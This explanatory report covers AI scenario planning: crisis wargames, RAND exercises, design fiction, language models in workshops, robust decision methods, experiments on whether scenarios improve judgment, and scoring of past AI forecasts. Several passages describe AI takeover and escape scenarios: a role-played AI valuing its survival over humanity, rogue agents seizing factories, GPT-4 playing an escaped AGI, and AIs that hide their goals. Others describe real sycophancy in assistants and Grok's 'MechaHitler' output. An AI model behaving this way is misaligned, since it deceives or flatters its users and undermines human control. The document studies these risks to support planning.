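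One participant plays the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes playing this role in a room of about a dozen people in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and the result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Adler points out that a person can't plan like a superintelligence. A game in which the humans outwit the AI is therefore poor evidence that they could do so in reality. It is more worrying when the AI wins with plans that an ordinary person thought of in half an hour, provided the facilitator was right to let those plans work.

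RAND's exercises are shorter and follow a script. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", in which ten or more people play senior American security officials advising the president. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls, and the agents have begun to take over factories.

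| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 4½ hours on average | 3 to 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Time covered by the story | Years | Months | About a week in Robot Insurgency |
| What determines the next turn | Players, dice and facilitator | Players, dice and facilitator | The script |
| Main use | Teaching players about AI competition | Exploring how a fast takeoff might go | Finding gaps in a government's preparations |

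Because RAND's second turn is the same whatever the players advise, the game can't show where a decision would lead, but it can show what officials would find they lacked. The most useful finding in Robot Insurgency was that the possible responses conflicted. Players wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan if China had launched the attack, but if a rogue AI had launched it, they needed China's help to lock down networks within days, and wrongly blaming China would have antagonised the partner they needed.

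All four groups discussed who was to blame, which is unsurprising because the script had withheld that information. The conflict between the responses is a more useful finding because the players had to work it out. Two groups also discussed how the public would react, including whether people would try to fight the AI themselves.

The players' experience differed a good deal between runs. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former officials. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts, while in another all eleven had government experience. Four runs are too few to separate the effect of experience from that of who happened to speak first. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

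RAND has since used the format on a larger scale. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* refers to hundreds of simulations. Another *Infinite Potential* report, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out attacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. Acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials also depended on the company's own account of the risks, and they spent time arguing over whether the attacks amounted to a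 national crisis.

In the second turn, an open-weight model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, and the ministers lost their influence over FlowGPT's developer. The invented regulator would face this problem in its "Everybody's Model" scenario. A written scenario could describe the same dilemma, but a reader can agree that ministers should act quickly without noticing that nobody has defined a crisis.

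### Why games don't give odds

Suppose a facilitator runs twenty games and the AI takes over in twelve. That 60 percent rate depends on the game's rules and the facilitator's judgment, so it isn't an estimate of the real chance of an AI takeover. If four faces of the six-sided die rolled at the start give the AI harmful goals, about two thirds of the games will begin with a harmful AI, however hard alignment is in reality. The facilitator's views also affect the result, because the facilitator decides whether a cyberattack works or a treaty holds. More games with the same rules would measure the effect of those rules more precisely, but wouldn't provide more evidence about the real chance of a takeover.

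Changing the rules on purpose can be more revealing. In one run of the AI Futures exercise, a competent American government was determined to prevent a takeover, and people won easily by pausing AI. In a variant, the competent and worried government was China's, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power, little to offer an American lab that was ahead and unafraid, and only about nine months before superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have pushed harder for a deal early on, so the result may reflect that group's bargaining as much as China's position. Two games are too few to establish the odds, but a planner could use them as a starting point for studying what the weaker side could offer in exchange for a pause.

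A planner can add possible moves, misunderstandings and information gaps from a game to a scenario set. A single session is enough to establish that a move is available, if subject experts agree that it could work. How often players chose the move is useful mainly for comparing groups of players or sets of rules.

### Stories for designers

Brian David Johnson, then a futurist at the chip-maker Intel, developed science fiction prototyping as a way for engineers to examine a technology before it exists. They write a short story based on real research and use it to improve the design. Johnson's 2011 book on the method sets out five steps, which an invented story about hospital AI can illustrate:

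1. Choose the technology and build a world around it. Every hospital in a region has an AI agent that manages its beds.
2. Introduce the event that changes things. The agents start to negotiate with each other over patients.
3. Work out what this does to people. A nurse finds that a frail man is due to move for the third time in a week, because each transfer made sense to the agents involved.
4. Bring the characters to a turning point. The nurse refuses to release the patient, and four other transfers collapse.
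5. Ask what the designers should learn. They might add a limit on moves per patient and let staff see the whole chain of trades.

A team working from driving forces might have written that "AI improves bed use by 9 percent". The story starts with one person's bad week, which makes the side effect easier to find.

Design fiction uses an object in place of a plot. The novelist Bruce Sterling coined the term in 2005 and later defined it as "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". A diegetic prototype is an invention that works inside a fictional world. Julian Bleecker, a designer and engineer who developed the idea in a 2009 essay, makes objects that might be found in such a world, including catalogues, manuals and magazine articles.

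Bleecker seems to have done this for AI in *AGI Wars*, which is written as a magazine review of a board game. Players choose what kind of advanced intelligence to steward. The review describes a game night in Oakland where a card announces a worldwide energy shortage and calls for players to spend influence. Two reading times appear above the article, 6 minutes 14 seconds for humans and 68 microseconds for AI agents, implying a world where publishers expect machines among their readers.

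These forms differ from a narrative forecast mainly in purpose. AI 2027 would fail as a forecast if events went very differently. The hospital story fails if the engineers learn nothing from it, even if hospitals later do exactly what it describes. A design fiction fails if nobody argues about the world its object comes from. These forms don't need dates or probabilities, so a planner who borrows from them still has to explain how the world gets from the present to the scenario. Readers can also mistake them for forecasts, as some investors seem to have done with Citrini's memo dated June 2028.

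The evidence that fiction changes decisions consists mostly of single cases. In June 1983, President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked his generals whether someone could really do that. They found that the danger was real, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had warned about such break-ins since the 1960s. The film brought old expert knowledge to someone with the power to act on it, but nobody knows how many other films had no effect on decisions or led officials to worry about the wrong thing.

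### Language models in a workshop

The fast Oxford procedure used language models for research before the workshops and for drafting afterwards. The insurer Unum told a model that it was an expert scenario planner trying to challenge a stated assumption, and asked for arguments on both sides with links to sources. Staff treated the answers as raw material and consulted the sources themselves. The food company Fazer gave a model 200- to 300-word descriptions of futures from a workshop and asked for a second opinion, including reasons why each future might be implausible. Fazer then had outside experts review the results.

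Ramirez and colleagues estimate that the models cut the time needed to produce the written and video versions of the scenarios by 50 percent at Fazer and 40 percent at Unum. Neither estimate comes from a timed comparison with a team doing the same work by hand, and drafting is only part of a scenario exercise. The article recommends repeated exchanges with a model rather than a single prompt, with people in charge of the reasoning and AI as a brainstorming partner.

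One of Fazer's prompts began "Make this alternative future description more captivating". Unum turned its scenarios into three-minute films, which executives found easier to discuss than text. Both choices help keep busy managers' attention, but they also add vivid detail that could bias probability estimates, so a team should ask managers for their estimates before showing the film.

Some developers want a model to run the whole procedure. *Deep Future* introduces an AI agent that chooses a focal question, collects driving forces, ranks them, builds scenarios and suggests strategies. The developer's own impression is that the prototype can do several days of analysis in 15 minutes, though not as well as an experienced facilitator. The case for using an agent for monitoring is more persuasive. The regulator would struggle to have someone read the news every day for four early warning signs,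 but an agent could do it cheaply.

Language models can also play in these games. In *Transcript of GPT-4 playing a rogue AGI in a Matrix Game*, Griffin and Riggs (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an escaped AI called ADA against six people. In a matrix game, players propose an action and argue over whether it would succeed, and an umpire then rolls dice, with odds that better arguments can shift. A human operator passed messages between GPT-4 and the other players, who didn't know they were playing against a language model. Griffin and Riggs judged its play confident and competent. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project later sought a developer for a version in which language models play everyone except the user, so that millions of people could take part without a facilitator. Such a game could test many more moves, but its results would depend on how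 the models portray presidents and executives.

### Fifty stories with one plot

A language model can write fifty scenarios in minutes, but they may all be very similar. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers ideas from GPT-4 for a very short story. Readers rated these stories as more creative on average than those by writers who had no help, but the stories also resembled each other more. This similarity is a bigger concern for scenario planners than for novelists, because planners need a set of scenarios that differ from one another.

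A hundred scenarios from one model represent far fewer than a hundred opinions, just as the five experts that one model played for Ross and Ross represented fewer than five. Models learn from published writing, and the published AI scenarios share advisers, sources and plots. A model trained on them will probably suggest futures that deserve attention but that the team already knows, such as an accident followed by a treaty, or an AI that hides its goals until it is too late.

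One remedy is to choose the combinations first and use the model only to write a story for each. The regulator could add the speed of AI-automated research to its two axes, which gives eight combinations, and ask for each story in a separate conversation. In four of the eight, large training runs would require approval by law. If an accident leads to the law in all four stories, the model has repeated one route to approval. The team could then rule out accidents and ask again, and might get a story in which a government introduces the law to collect licence fees.

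Language models tend to agree with their users, which is a more serious problem when they critique a scenario than when they write one. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that AI assistants gave an argument warmer feedback when users said they liked it and harsher feedback when users said they didn't. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people too much. A manager who asks "What do you think of our scenario?" may therefore get encouragement and only minor objections. A team can check for this by submitting the scenario twice, once as its own work and once as a competitor's. Objections that appear only in the second case depend on how the team presented the scenario, and someone still has to judge whether they are right.

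### Letting a model mark the predictions

Models might also help check how accurate old scenarios were. In an early trial, *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract and grade predictions from Kokotajlo's 2021 story. A person had found 33 predictions. The model listed 29, of which the person accepted 23, including two they had overlooked. The model also merged some separate claims, missed others and invented deadlines. For instance, it turned a passage about China and Taiwan in the story's 2024 into a prediction for 2030.

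The grading went worse. Both graders scored the predictions for 2022 and 2023 from 0 for wrong to 2 for right, and the average gap between them was 0.75. The person had marked 12 of those predictions right, 5 ambiguous or partly right and 2 wrong. A grader that gave every one of them full marks would have had an average gap of only

(12 × 0 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 19 ≈ 0.47.

By this measure, o3-mini did worse than a grader that approved every prediction would have. It had no web access, whereas the person used the web for some of the predictions, and many of its explanations were reasonable given what it knew. But it also graded a prediction for 2030 as if that year had already passed.

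The model's errors explain only part of the gap. The human grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several grades after talking to Eli Lifland. A second person might also have disagreed with the first by a fair amount, so a proper test would compare the model with several people.

Newer models can search the web and check a claim against many documents, which should remove most of the errors that came from missing facts. The 2025 trial's author hoped that web search and a more careful procedure would reduce the gap to about 0.2. Search helps with a prediction about the cost of a training run, but much less with "the hype is building", one of the 2021 claims, because two graders can read the same news and still disagree about whether it came true. For claims like that, people have to define terms such as "hype" before they ask a model to check them.

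## Testing strategies against scenarios, and whether it improves decisions

A team can test its plans against a set of scenarios, whether they come from a workshop, a game or a language model. A robust strategy does acceptably in many different futures, though it may not be the best plan for any single one, including the one most people expect.

Suppose the regulator from the earlier example has a fixed budget. It can spend everything on inspecting the leading AI labs, spend everything on policing how people use AI, or split the money. How well each plan works depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the leading ones. The scores below are invented, and higher is better:

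| Plan | Open models far behind | About a year behind | Close behind | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect labs | 9 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Split | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Police use | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

If the likeliest future is one where open models fall far behind, the best plan for that future is to inspect the labs. But inspections achieve nothing if open models stay close behind, because anyone can then run a dangerous system without a lab's help. Splitting the money scores at least 4 in every scenario.

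The last column applies minimax regret, a decision rule from the statistician Leonard Savage. For each plan in each future,

regret = best score any plan gets in that future − this plan's score.

If open models stay close behind, policing use scores 7 and inspecting labs scores 0, so inspecting labs has a regret of 7. The rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is splitting the money.

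The rule needs no probabilities, but its result depends on which futures the team has written. If the team had left out the future in which open models stay close behind, the largest regrets would be 2 for inspecting labs, 3 for splitting and 6 for policing use, so the regulator would inspect labs instead.

The answer also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose a new plan scores 12 if open models are close behind and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 9, so the regulator wouldn't choose it. But it raises the best score in the first case from 7 to 12, which increases the largest regret of splitting to 8. Policing use still has a largest regret of 6, so it becomes the new choice. It is hard to justify switching plans because of an option the regulator would reject. Comparing the plans' worst scores avoids this problem but ignores all their other scores.

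A regulator that is willing to use rough probabilities can check what the robust choice costs. If the other two futures are equally likely, inspecting labs scores 6.5 on average across them and splitting scores 6. Splitting is then better overall if the probability *p* that open models stay close behind satisfies

4p + 6(1 − p) > 6.5(1 − p), or p > 11 percent.

### Searching for the conditions that break a plan

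Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, extends this kind of test to thousands of futures. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the method's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

The method grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of combat. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight instead. Lempert later argued that the sceptics had asked the wrong question, because a model that can't predict a war might still help a government decide which forces to send.

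Analysts using the method begin with a plan and a list of uncertainties. They run a computer model of the plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions, then use a statistical search to find a short description of the runs in which the plan misses its goals. That description becomes a scenario. The analysts then revise the plan to deal with that scenario and run the model again. Analysts using intuitive logics, by contrast, write the scenarios before they test the plan.

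For example, the regulator's inspection plan might fail in 2,000 of 10,000 runs. The search might find that 1,700 of those failures occur in the 2,100 runs where open models trail leading models by less than eight months and inspectors take more than six months to approve a new model. The regulator would then know that it should speed up its approvals and watch the gap between open and leading models. The 2,000 failures would not mean that the plan has a 20 percent chance of failing, because analysts choose the runs to cover a wide range of assumptions, including unlikely ones.

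An early study by Lempert and David Robalino compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. They used 1,611 futures that differed in 30 uncertain inputs, such as how fast clean technology gets cheaper. All the futures matched the record of economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

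Subsidies alone and no policy consistently did worse than a tax alone or a tax combined with subsidies. The tax alone was best if new technology spread easily and warming did little damage, and the combination was best otherwise. The combination was the safer choice because it did only slightly worse than the tax alone in the futures that favoured the tax, while the tax alone did much worse in the others. While Lempert and Robalino were writing up these results, a search program looked for plausible futures that would contradict the results and found none.

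The search could only find futures that the model could produce. This is a bigger problem for AI. Lempert and Robalino could reject any combination of inputs that failed to reproduce 50 years of history, but advanced AI has a much shorter record. Existing models also leave out a lot. Epoch AI's GATE, for instance, could supply thousands of runs, but it doesn't model competing firms, so it couldn't test a plan that depends on how rival labs behave.

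### Simpler tests for AI strategies

AI planners can run a similar test by hand with a few scenarios. Convergence Analysis gives the example of Anthropic, which considers three possibilities for how hard it will be to make AI safe. The company works on techniques for making AI safer and on ways to measure how safe a system is. If safety turns out to be easy, the measurements can confirm that a system is safe. If it is nearly impossible, the techniques will fail, but the measurements could provide evidence to convince others of the danger.

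The work on measurement is therefore useful in all three scenarios. But these scenarios differ only in how hard safety is, and a warning is much less useful if AI advances too fast for anyone to act on it. Convergence Analysis suggests combining the three levels of difficulty with three speeds of progress to make nine scenarios. Difficulty and speed need testing together because fast progress might be welcome if safety is easy but disastrous if it is hard.

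A strategy can also look robust because the scenarios end too soon. A 1 percent annual risk of existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, compounds to about 63 percent over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A policy that held the risk at 1 percent a year could pass every test in a scenario set that stops in 2030.

### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed that anyone who recommends a policy should test it by trying to write a believable story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story is ignoring an action that would clearly serve their interests.

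The group tried this on its own proposals while working on the recommended future that became AI 2040. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers. Both would have good reasons to cheat, so each would need a way to check on the other, and much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. The writers added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. The exercise also changed what they thought governments should work on now.

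Their example of a policy that fails is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has an AI that makes its research 50 times as fast but may not be loyal, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain can keep using the AI and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and lose its lead. The law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it doesn't help much with this choice, because a court can award damages only if it still exists after the disaster.

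Supporters of the law could reply that they are worried about criminals misusing AI, in which case the courts would survive and companies would have a reason to be careful. AI Futures Project accepts this reply and says the debate should turn to which future is more plausible. It also accepts that a modest policy doesn't have to solve the whole problem. A scenario writer can look for a future in which the policy matters and ask how much they had to distort their usual story to produce it.

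The test's main limit is that a policy needs only one good story to pass. The regulator's plan to inspect labs would pass easily with a story in which open models fall far behind, but the plan would be useless if they didn't. The group doesn't claim that passing is enough. It compares the story to the blueprint a builder must submit when bidding for a contract, and it wants policies to work in other plausible futures too.

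Writing a story can also make its author too confident, and readers can get stuck on details that don't matter to the argument. One reader objected that national leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone pursues their interests may be unrealistic. The group allows for such behaviour if the writer explains it, which leaves much to the writer's judgment, as with the president's offer to China in AI 2040.

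### Whether scenarios reduce overconfidence

These tests are worth the time only if they improve decisions. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment and found only three, all with students. Two tested the common claim that scenarios reduce overconfidence, with opposite results.

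In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher and leading advocate of scenario planning, reported that MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios. The students chose which strategic issues to forecast, such as a company's profit margin or market share. A student who had expected a margin of 8 to 10 percent might now say 5 to 12. The experiment had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they were thinking about the question a second time.

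Schoemaker's explanation was that detailed stories make extreme outcomes seem more believable, so the conjunction fallacy partly offsets overconfidence. But Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023) that they couldn't reproduce the effect in a similar experiment.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), Kuhn and Sniezek gave 186 psychology students one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast figures such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over the next 50 years. Students who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than the control group, who had read none. Reading two conflicting scenarios didn't make students less confident than reading one.

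The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek's main result concerns how confident people said they were. Someone can reasonably widen a range and feel surer of it, since a wider range is more likely to contain the answer. Kuhn and Sniezek measured ranges separately and found that the number and type of scenarios affected them. A planner who wants to know whether scenarios have made a team more cautious should therefore look at the team's ranges, not its stated confidence.

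Seeing one scenario can also change people's forecasts for another. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people made more extreme forecasts for a scenario, and were more confident in them, if they had also seen its opposite. The opposite scenario described a different future, so it shouldn't have changed what they expected in the first.

### Experts at American transport agencies

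Phadnis and colleagues then ran their own studies with people who make or advise on real decisions. They held one-day workshops at three American agencies that were planning roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The participants, who included company heads, transport managers and government planners, answered the same questions before and after using the scenarios.

The experts often changed their judgments, but not all in the same direction. At a state transport department, they changed 55 percent of 343 judgments after seeing several scenarios, counting changes in either their recommendation or their confidence in it. At an ocean port, they changed about 70 percent of 285 judgments, but average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 percent because some became surer and others less sure.

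The port's experts had also answered the questions after working through just one scenario. Of the judgments they changed about investments that suited that scenario, 63 percent became more favourable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgments. People who make plans after reading one vivid AI story may be swayed in the same way. However, the experts' own votes had determined which investments suited the scenario, so part of the effect may be people giving the same opinion twice. Experts who had been certain of a judgment beforehand were much less likely to change it.

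At a federal agency, 27 experts recommended how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. Before a scenario workshop, 65 percent of their answers favoured committing to specific projects, the least flexible approach. After they had seen several scenarios, 50 percent of their answers did. Support for one of the more flexible approaches rose from 12 to 23 percent.

This is good evidence that a scenario workshop can change what experienced people recommend, but it is weaker evidence that the scenarios caused the change. The agencies wanted everyone's advice, so there was no control group. The workshops also asked participants to identify investments that would do well in every scenario, and that request alone may have made flexibility more attractive.

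In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment on managing a fishery, giving participants a computer tool that presented the future as either scenarios or forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but those shown scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

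The participants' choices were on record, so nobody had to rely on their opinion of the tool. But a robust choice isn't always a better one. In the regulator's case, people who focused on the worst future would split the budget even if that future's probability were well below 11 percent, and would do a little worse on average as a result.

### People who feel helped

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. For example, people may support a plan described as saving 200 of 600 jobs but reject the same plan described as losing 400. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but this result is much weaker because the students rated their own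 decisions.

An experiment by Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, shows how misleading such assessments can be. They gave 68 business students 20 weeks of sales figures for six phones and tablets. The students had to forecast the next week's demand and decide how many of each product to make. Some also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language:

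| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected sales (units) | Rated usefulness for forecasting (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 | – |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 | 4.38 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 | 4.25 |

The students who received scenarios made worse forecasts and worse production decisions, but they thought the scenarios had helped. The scenarios also didn't reduce their overconfidence. Goodwin and colleagues generated the sales figures by adding random variation to a constant average of 125 units. Their analysis suggests that students read too much into these random movements because they believed the optimistic scenario and ignored the pessimistic one when the latest figure was high, and did the reverse when it was low.

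The experiment was a harsh test, because the scenarios contained no information about demand and the best response was to ignore them. A government, however, might learn something new from a scenario about chip shortages. The result therefore doesn't show that scenarios harm long-range planning, and neither do Tetlock's exercises with Canada and Japan. But it does show that high ratings from participants are poor evidence that a workshop improved their decisions. Most praise for scenario exercises comes from participants, including the managers who were enthusiastic about the faster Oxford procedure.

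### Companies that use scenarios

By 1981, 38 percent of the thousand largest American companies said they used scenario planning. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis linked its use to faster growth, higher returns on capital and higher profits. Phadnis and colleagues point out that success could instead lead to scenario planning, since successful companies can more easily afford planners.

In a 2018 study, René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum compared ratings of how well companies were preparing for the future in 2008 with the companies' performance in 2015. The best-prepared companies were 33 percent more profitable than the average. Because the ratings came first, the later profits can't have paid for the planning. But good management may have led to both the planning and the profits. The ratings also covered every kind of work on the future, such as monitoring new technology, so they don't isolate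 the effect of scenarios.

A company can also write scenarios and then not use them. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of climate reports from 24 large Australian companies, many of which treated scenario planning as a "box-ticking" exercise. Most said little about how they had built their scenarios or used them in their strategy, and only some described a concrete change in their investments or business. Their assumptions differed, which made the companies hard to compare and left them room to pick favourable futures. A law that required AI companies to publish scenarios could have the same result unless it also required them to report what they had changed.

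Reviewers disagree about how strong the case for scenarios is. Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, found that practitioners had written much of the literature and mostly relied on anecdotes. He identified three aims: to understand what causes events, to change how leaders think, and to improve decisions. A workshop could achieve the first two without improving decisions. Chermack and colleagues, including Schoemaker and Phadnis, wrote in 2026 of the method's "proven advantages" for strategy, learning and decision-making. The experiments support the narrower claim that scenarios can change people's judgments and make flexible or robust plans more appealing.

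### Why good trials are rare

It is hard to tell whether scenarios improve decisions by comparing organisations' results, because the outcome of a 30-year investment depends on many things besides how people chose it. Companies also seldom publish how they make strategy, and consultants run scenario exercises in very different ways. Researchers can recruit students more easily than chief executives, but students have less experience of strategic decisions.

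Some researchers also distrust experiments on principle, arguing that strategy depends on a complicated environment that a laboratory leaves out. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that researchers can still test parts of the process, just as doctors test a drug on its own even if patients will also receive other treatment. They recommend using case studies to suggest how scenarios work and experiments to test those explanations. They expect results to vary between groups, so they would look for an effect that appears in most settings and wouldn't reject it after one failure.

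Trials of scenario planning are also expensive because people do it in groups. Participants influence each other, so twelve managers in the same workshop don't provide twelve independent results. A trial comparing 30 scenario workshops with 30 ordinary planning sessions, each with a dozen managers, would need 720 managers but give only 60 independent results.

Smaller trials would be practical for AI, because organisations such as RAND already bring officials together for exercises. Before an exercise, the organisers could randomly give half the participants a scenario set and the other half a forecast of the same length. Each participant would then divide the same budget alone, before any discussion. Judges who didn't know what each person had read could score the budgets against a range of futures, including some not in the scenario set.

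## How earlier AI scenarios compare with what happened

A scenario can improve a decision without coming true, so its accuracy has to be judged separately from its usefulness. Several AI scenarios are now old enough to compare with what happened.

A grader turns the story into a list of claims, then judges how right each claim was and how hard it was to make. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* uses a scale that the research group Arb had applied to the predictions of famous futurists. A claim scores 2 if it is clearly right, 1 if it is ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it is clearly wrong. Difficulty ranges from 1, if people already knew the claim, to 5, if no trend supported it. Multiplying the two gives a "smartness" score, so a correct claim earns 10 points if it was very hard to make and 2 if it was obvious.

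This scoring rewards bold claims. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story "What 2026 Looks Like" averaged 3.37 points per claim. A claim of difficulty 5 earns 10 points if it is clearly right, so adding one with more than about a 34 percent chance of being clearly right would be expected to raise that average. Readers deciding how far to trust a writer need to look at correctness separately.

Near misses are the hardest predictions to grade. In the 2021 story, the largest training run of 2024 takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. The grader considered this one of the best predictions, but at first cited a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴, a fourteenth as much. A commenter suggested a better comparison, xAI's Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵. A prediction that is off by a factor of two may deserve full marks, and one off by a factor of 14 probably doesn't, but a grader should decide how large an error to accept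 before looking up the answer.

How much a wrong date matters also depends on what the forecast is used for. Collier points out that the story put the American battle with China over chips in 2024, but the battle began in 2022. The prediction was still good for someone asking whether the restrictions would come, but the error would have been costly for a company using it to plan its 2023 chip sales.

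### The 2021 story

The grader marked 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. Counting a partly right claim as half a success gives these results:

| Year described | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 67% |

This averages 1.34 on the scale from 0 to 2, slightly below the 1.43 that the grader published. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead, so the comparison favors Kokotajlo.

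In the story, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that AI companies would earn enough in 2023 to recover their training costs within a year or so. He also predicted that AI models would write "notes to self" before answering, and that groups of models would check each other's work. He called these groups "bureaucracies"; developers now call them agent frameworks. He predicted that the age of the AI assistant would begin in 2026, and here he was too cautious, if anything. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots that year, but in his 2026 review of the story he put the number in the billions.

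One of the story's worst misses was its prediction that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 because the industry had built many new plants. Seven plants opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. In the story, excitement about AI also fades in 2024 because chatbots have already gained most of the users they are going to get.

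The other large miss was AI propaganda. Kokotajlo expected it to grow so much that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would be using separate sets of online services. He told Collier that he had basically missed this, and suggested that technology companies had become less willing to take sides. But he also said he remains very unsure how large the effect of propaganda is, because the people who run propaganda networks don't publish their results. A grader can confidently mark the prediction about separate services wrong, but would find it much harder to judge how much hidden persuasion there is.

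Kokotajlo's story was generally more accurate about technology than about society. It also predicted some developments correctly but was wrong about how they would happen. Kokotajlo thought companies would produce AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research. If each claim were scored separately, the agents would count as a hit and the games as a miss, but the miss would matter more to someone who wanted to use his reasoning to predict the next step.

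Even careful readers disagree about individual claims. In the story, nobody trains a substantially bigger model in 2024. The grader listed this among the most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as wrong because some companies did train bigger models.

Collier asked how much this record should make her believe AI 2027. Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." AI 2027 looks fewer years ahead than the earlier scenario but includes more changes in technology, such as AI that learns continuously and AI that takes over research. The record is also subject to a selection effect, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers mostly return to the forecasts that did well.

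### AI 2027 at 65 and then 75 percent

Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated AI 2027's pace, the speed at which the world is moving through the story, in February 2026. The predictions about 2025 that they checked included these:

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
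| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench miss is larger than it looks because the best score was already 72 percent when the team made the forecast. In the story, the score then rose 13 points, but the actual gain was 2.5.

The overall figure of about 65 percent depends on how the team combined its results. Averaging within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across the categories, gave 58 to 66 percent. Treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The team reasonably preferred the lower figures, which made its record look worse, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less informative than direct signs of what AI can do.

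Coding time horizons advanced at 104 percent of the pace predicted by a typical run of the team's 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 66 percent of the pace shown in the faulty graph the team had published. A test of what the public was told should use the lower figure, because readers saw the graph.

The team graded much of the text in words. It judged that AI agents had arrived on schedule and, as in the story, had struggled to win many ordinary users. It gave itself little credit for predicting that companies would write documents on how their models should behave, because companies were already doing so when the story came out. The story also said that 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The team noted a possible counterexample, when xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the story had excluded behaviour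 that users provoke, but users had provoked only some of Grok's behaviour.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. At 75 percent, the figure they used, AI would automate coding in mid-2027. Part of the increase from their earlier estimate may come from a change in the list of predictions, because the team had removed the computing predictions for late 2025 and the old benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench one that missed. Removing old predictions is reasonable when measuring how fast AI is moving now, but any judgment of the forecasters should include their early mistakes.

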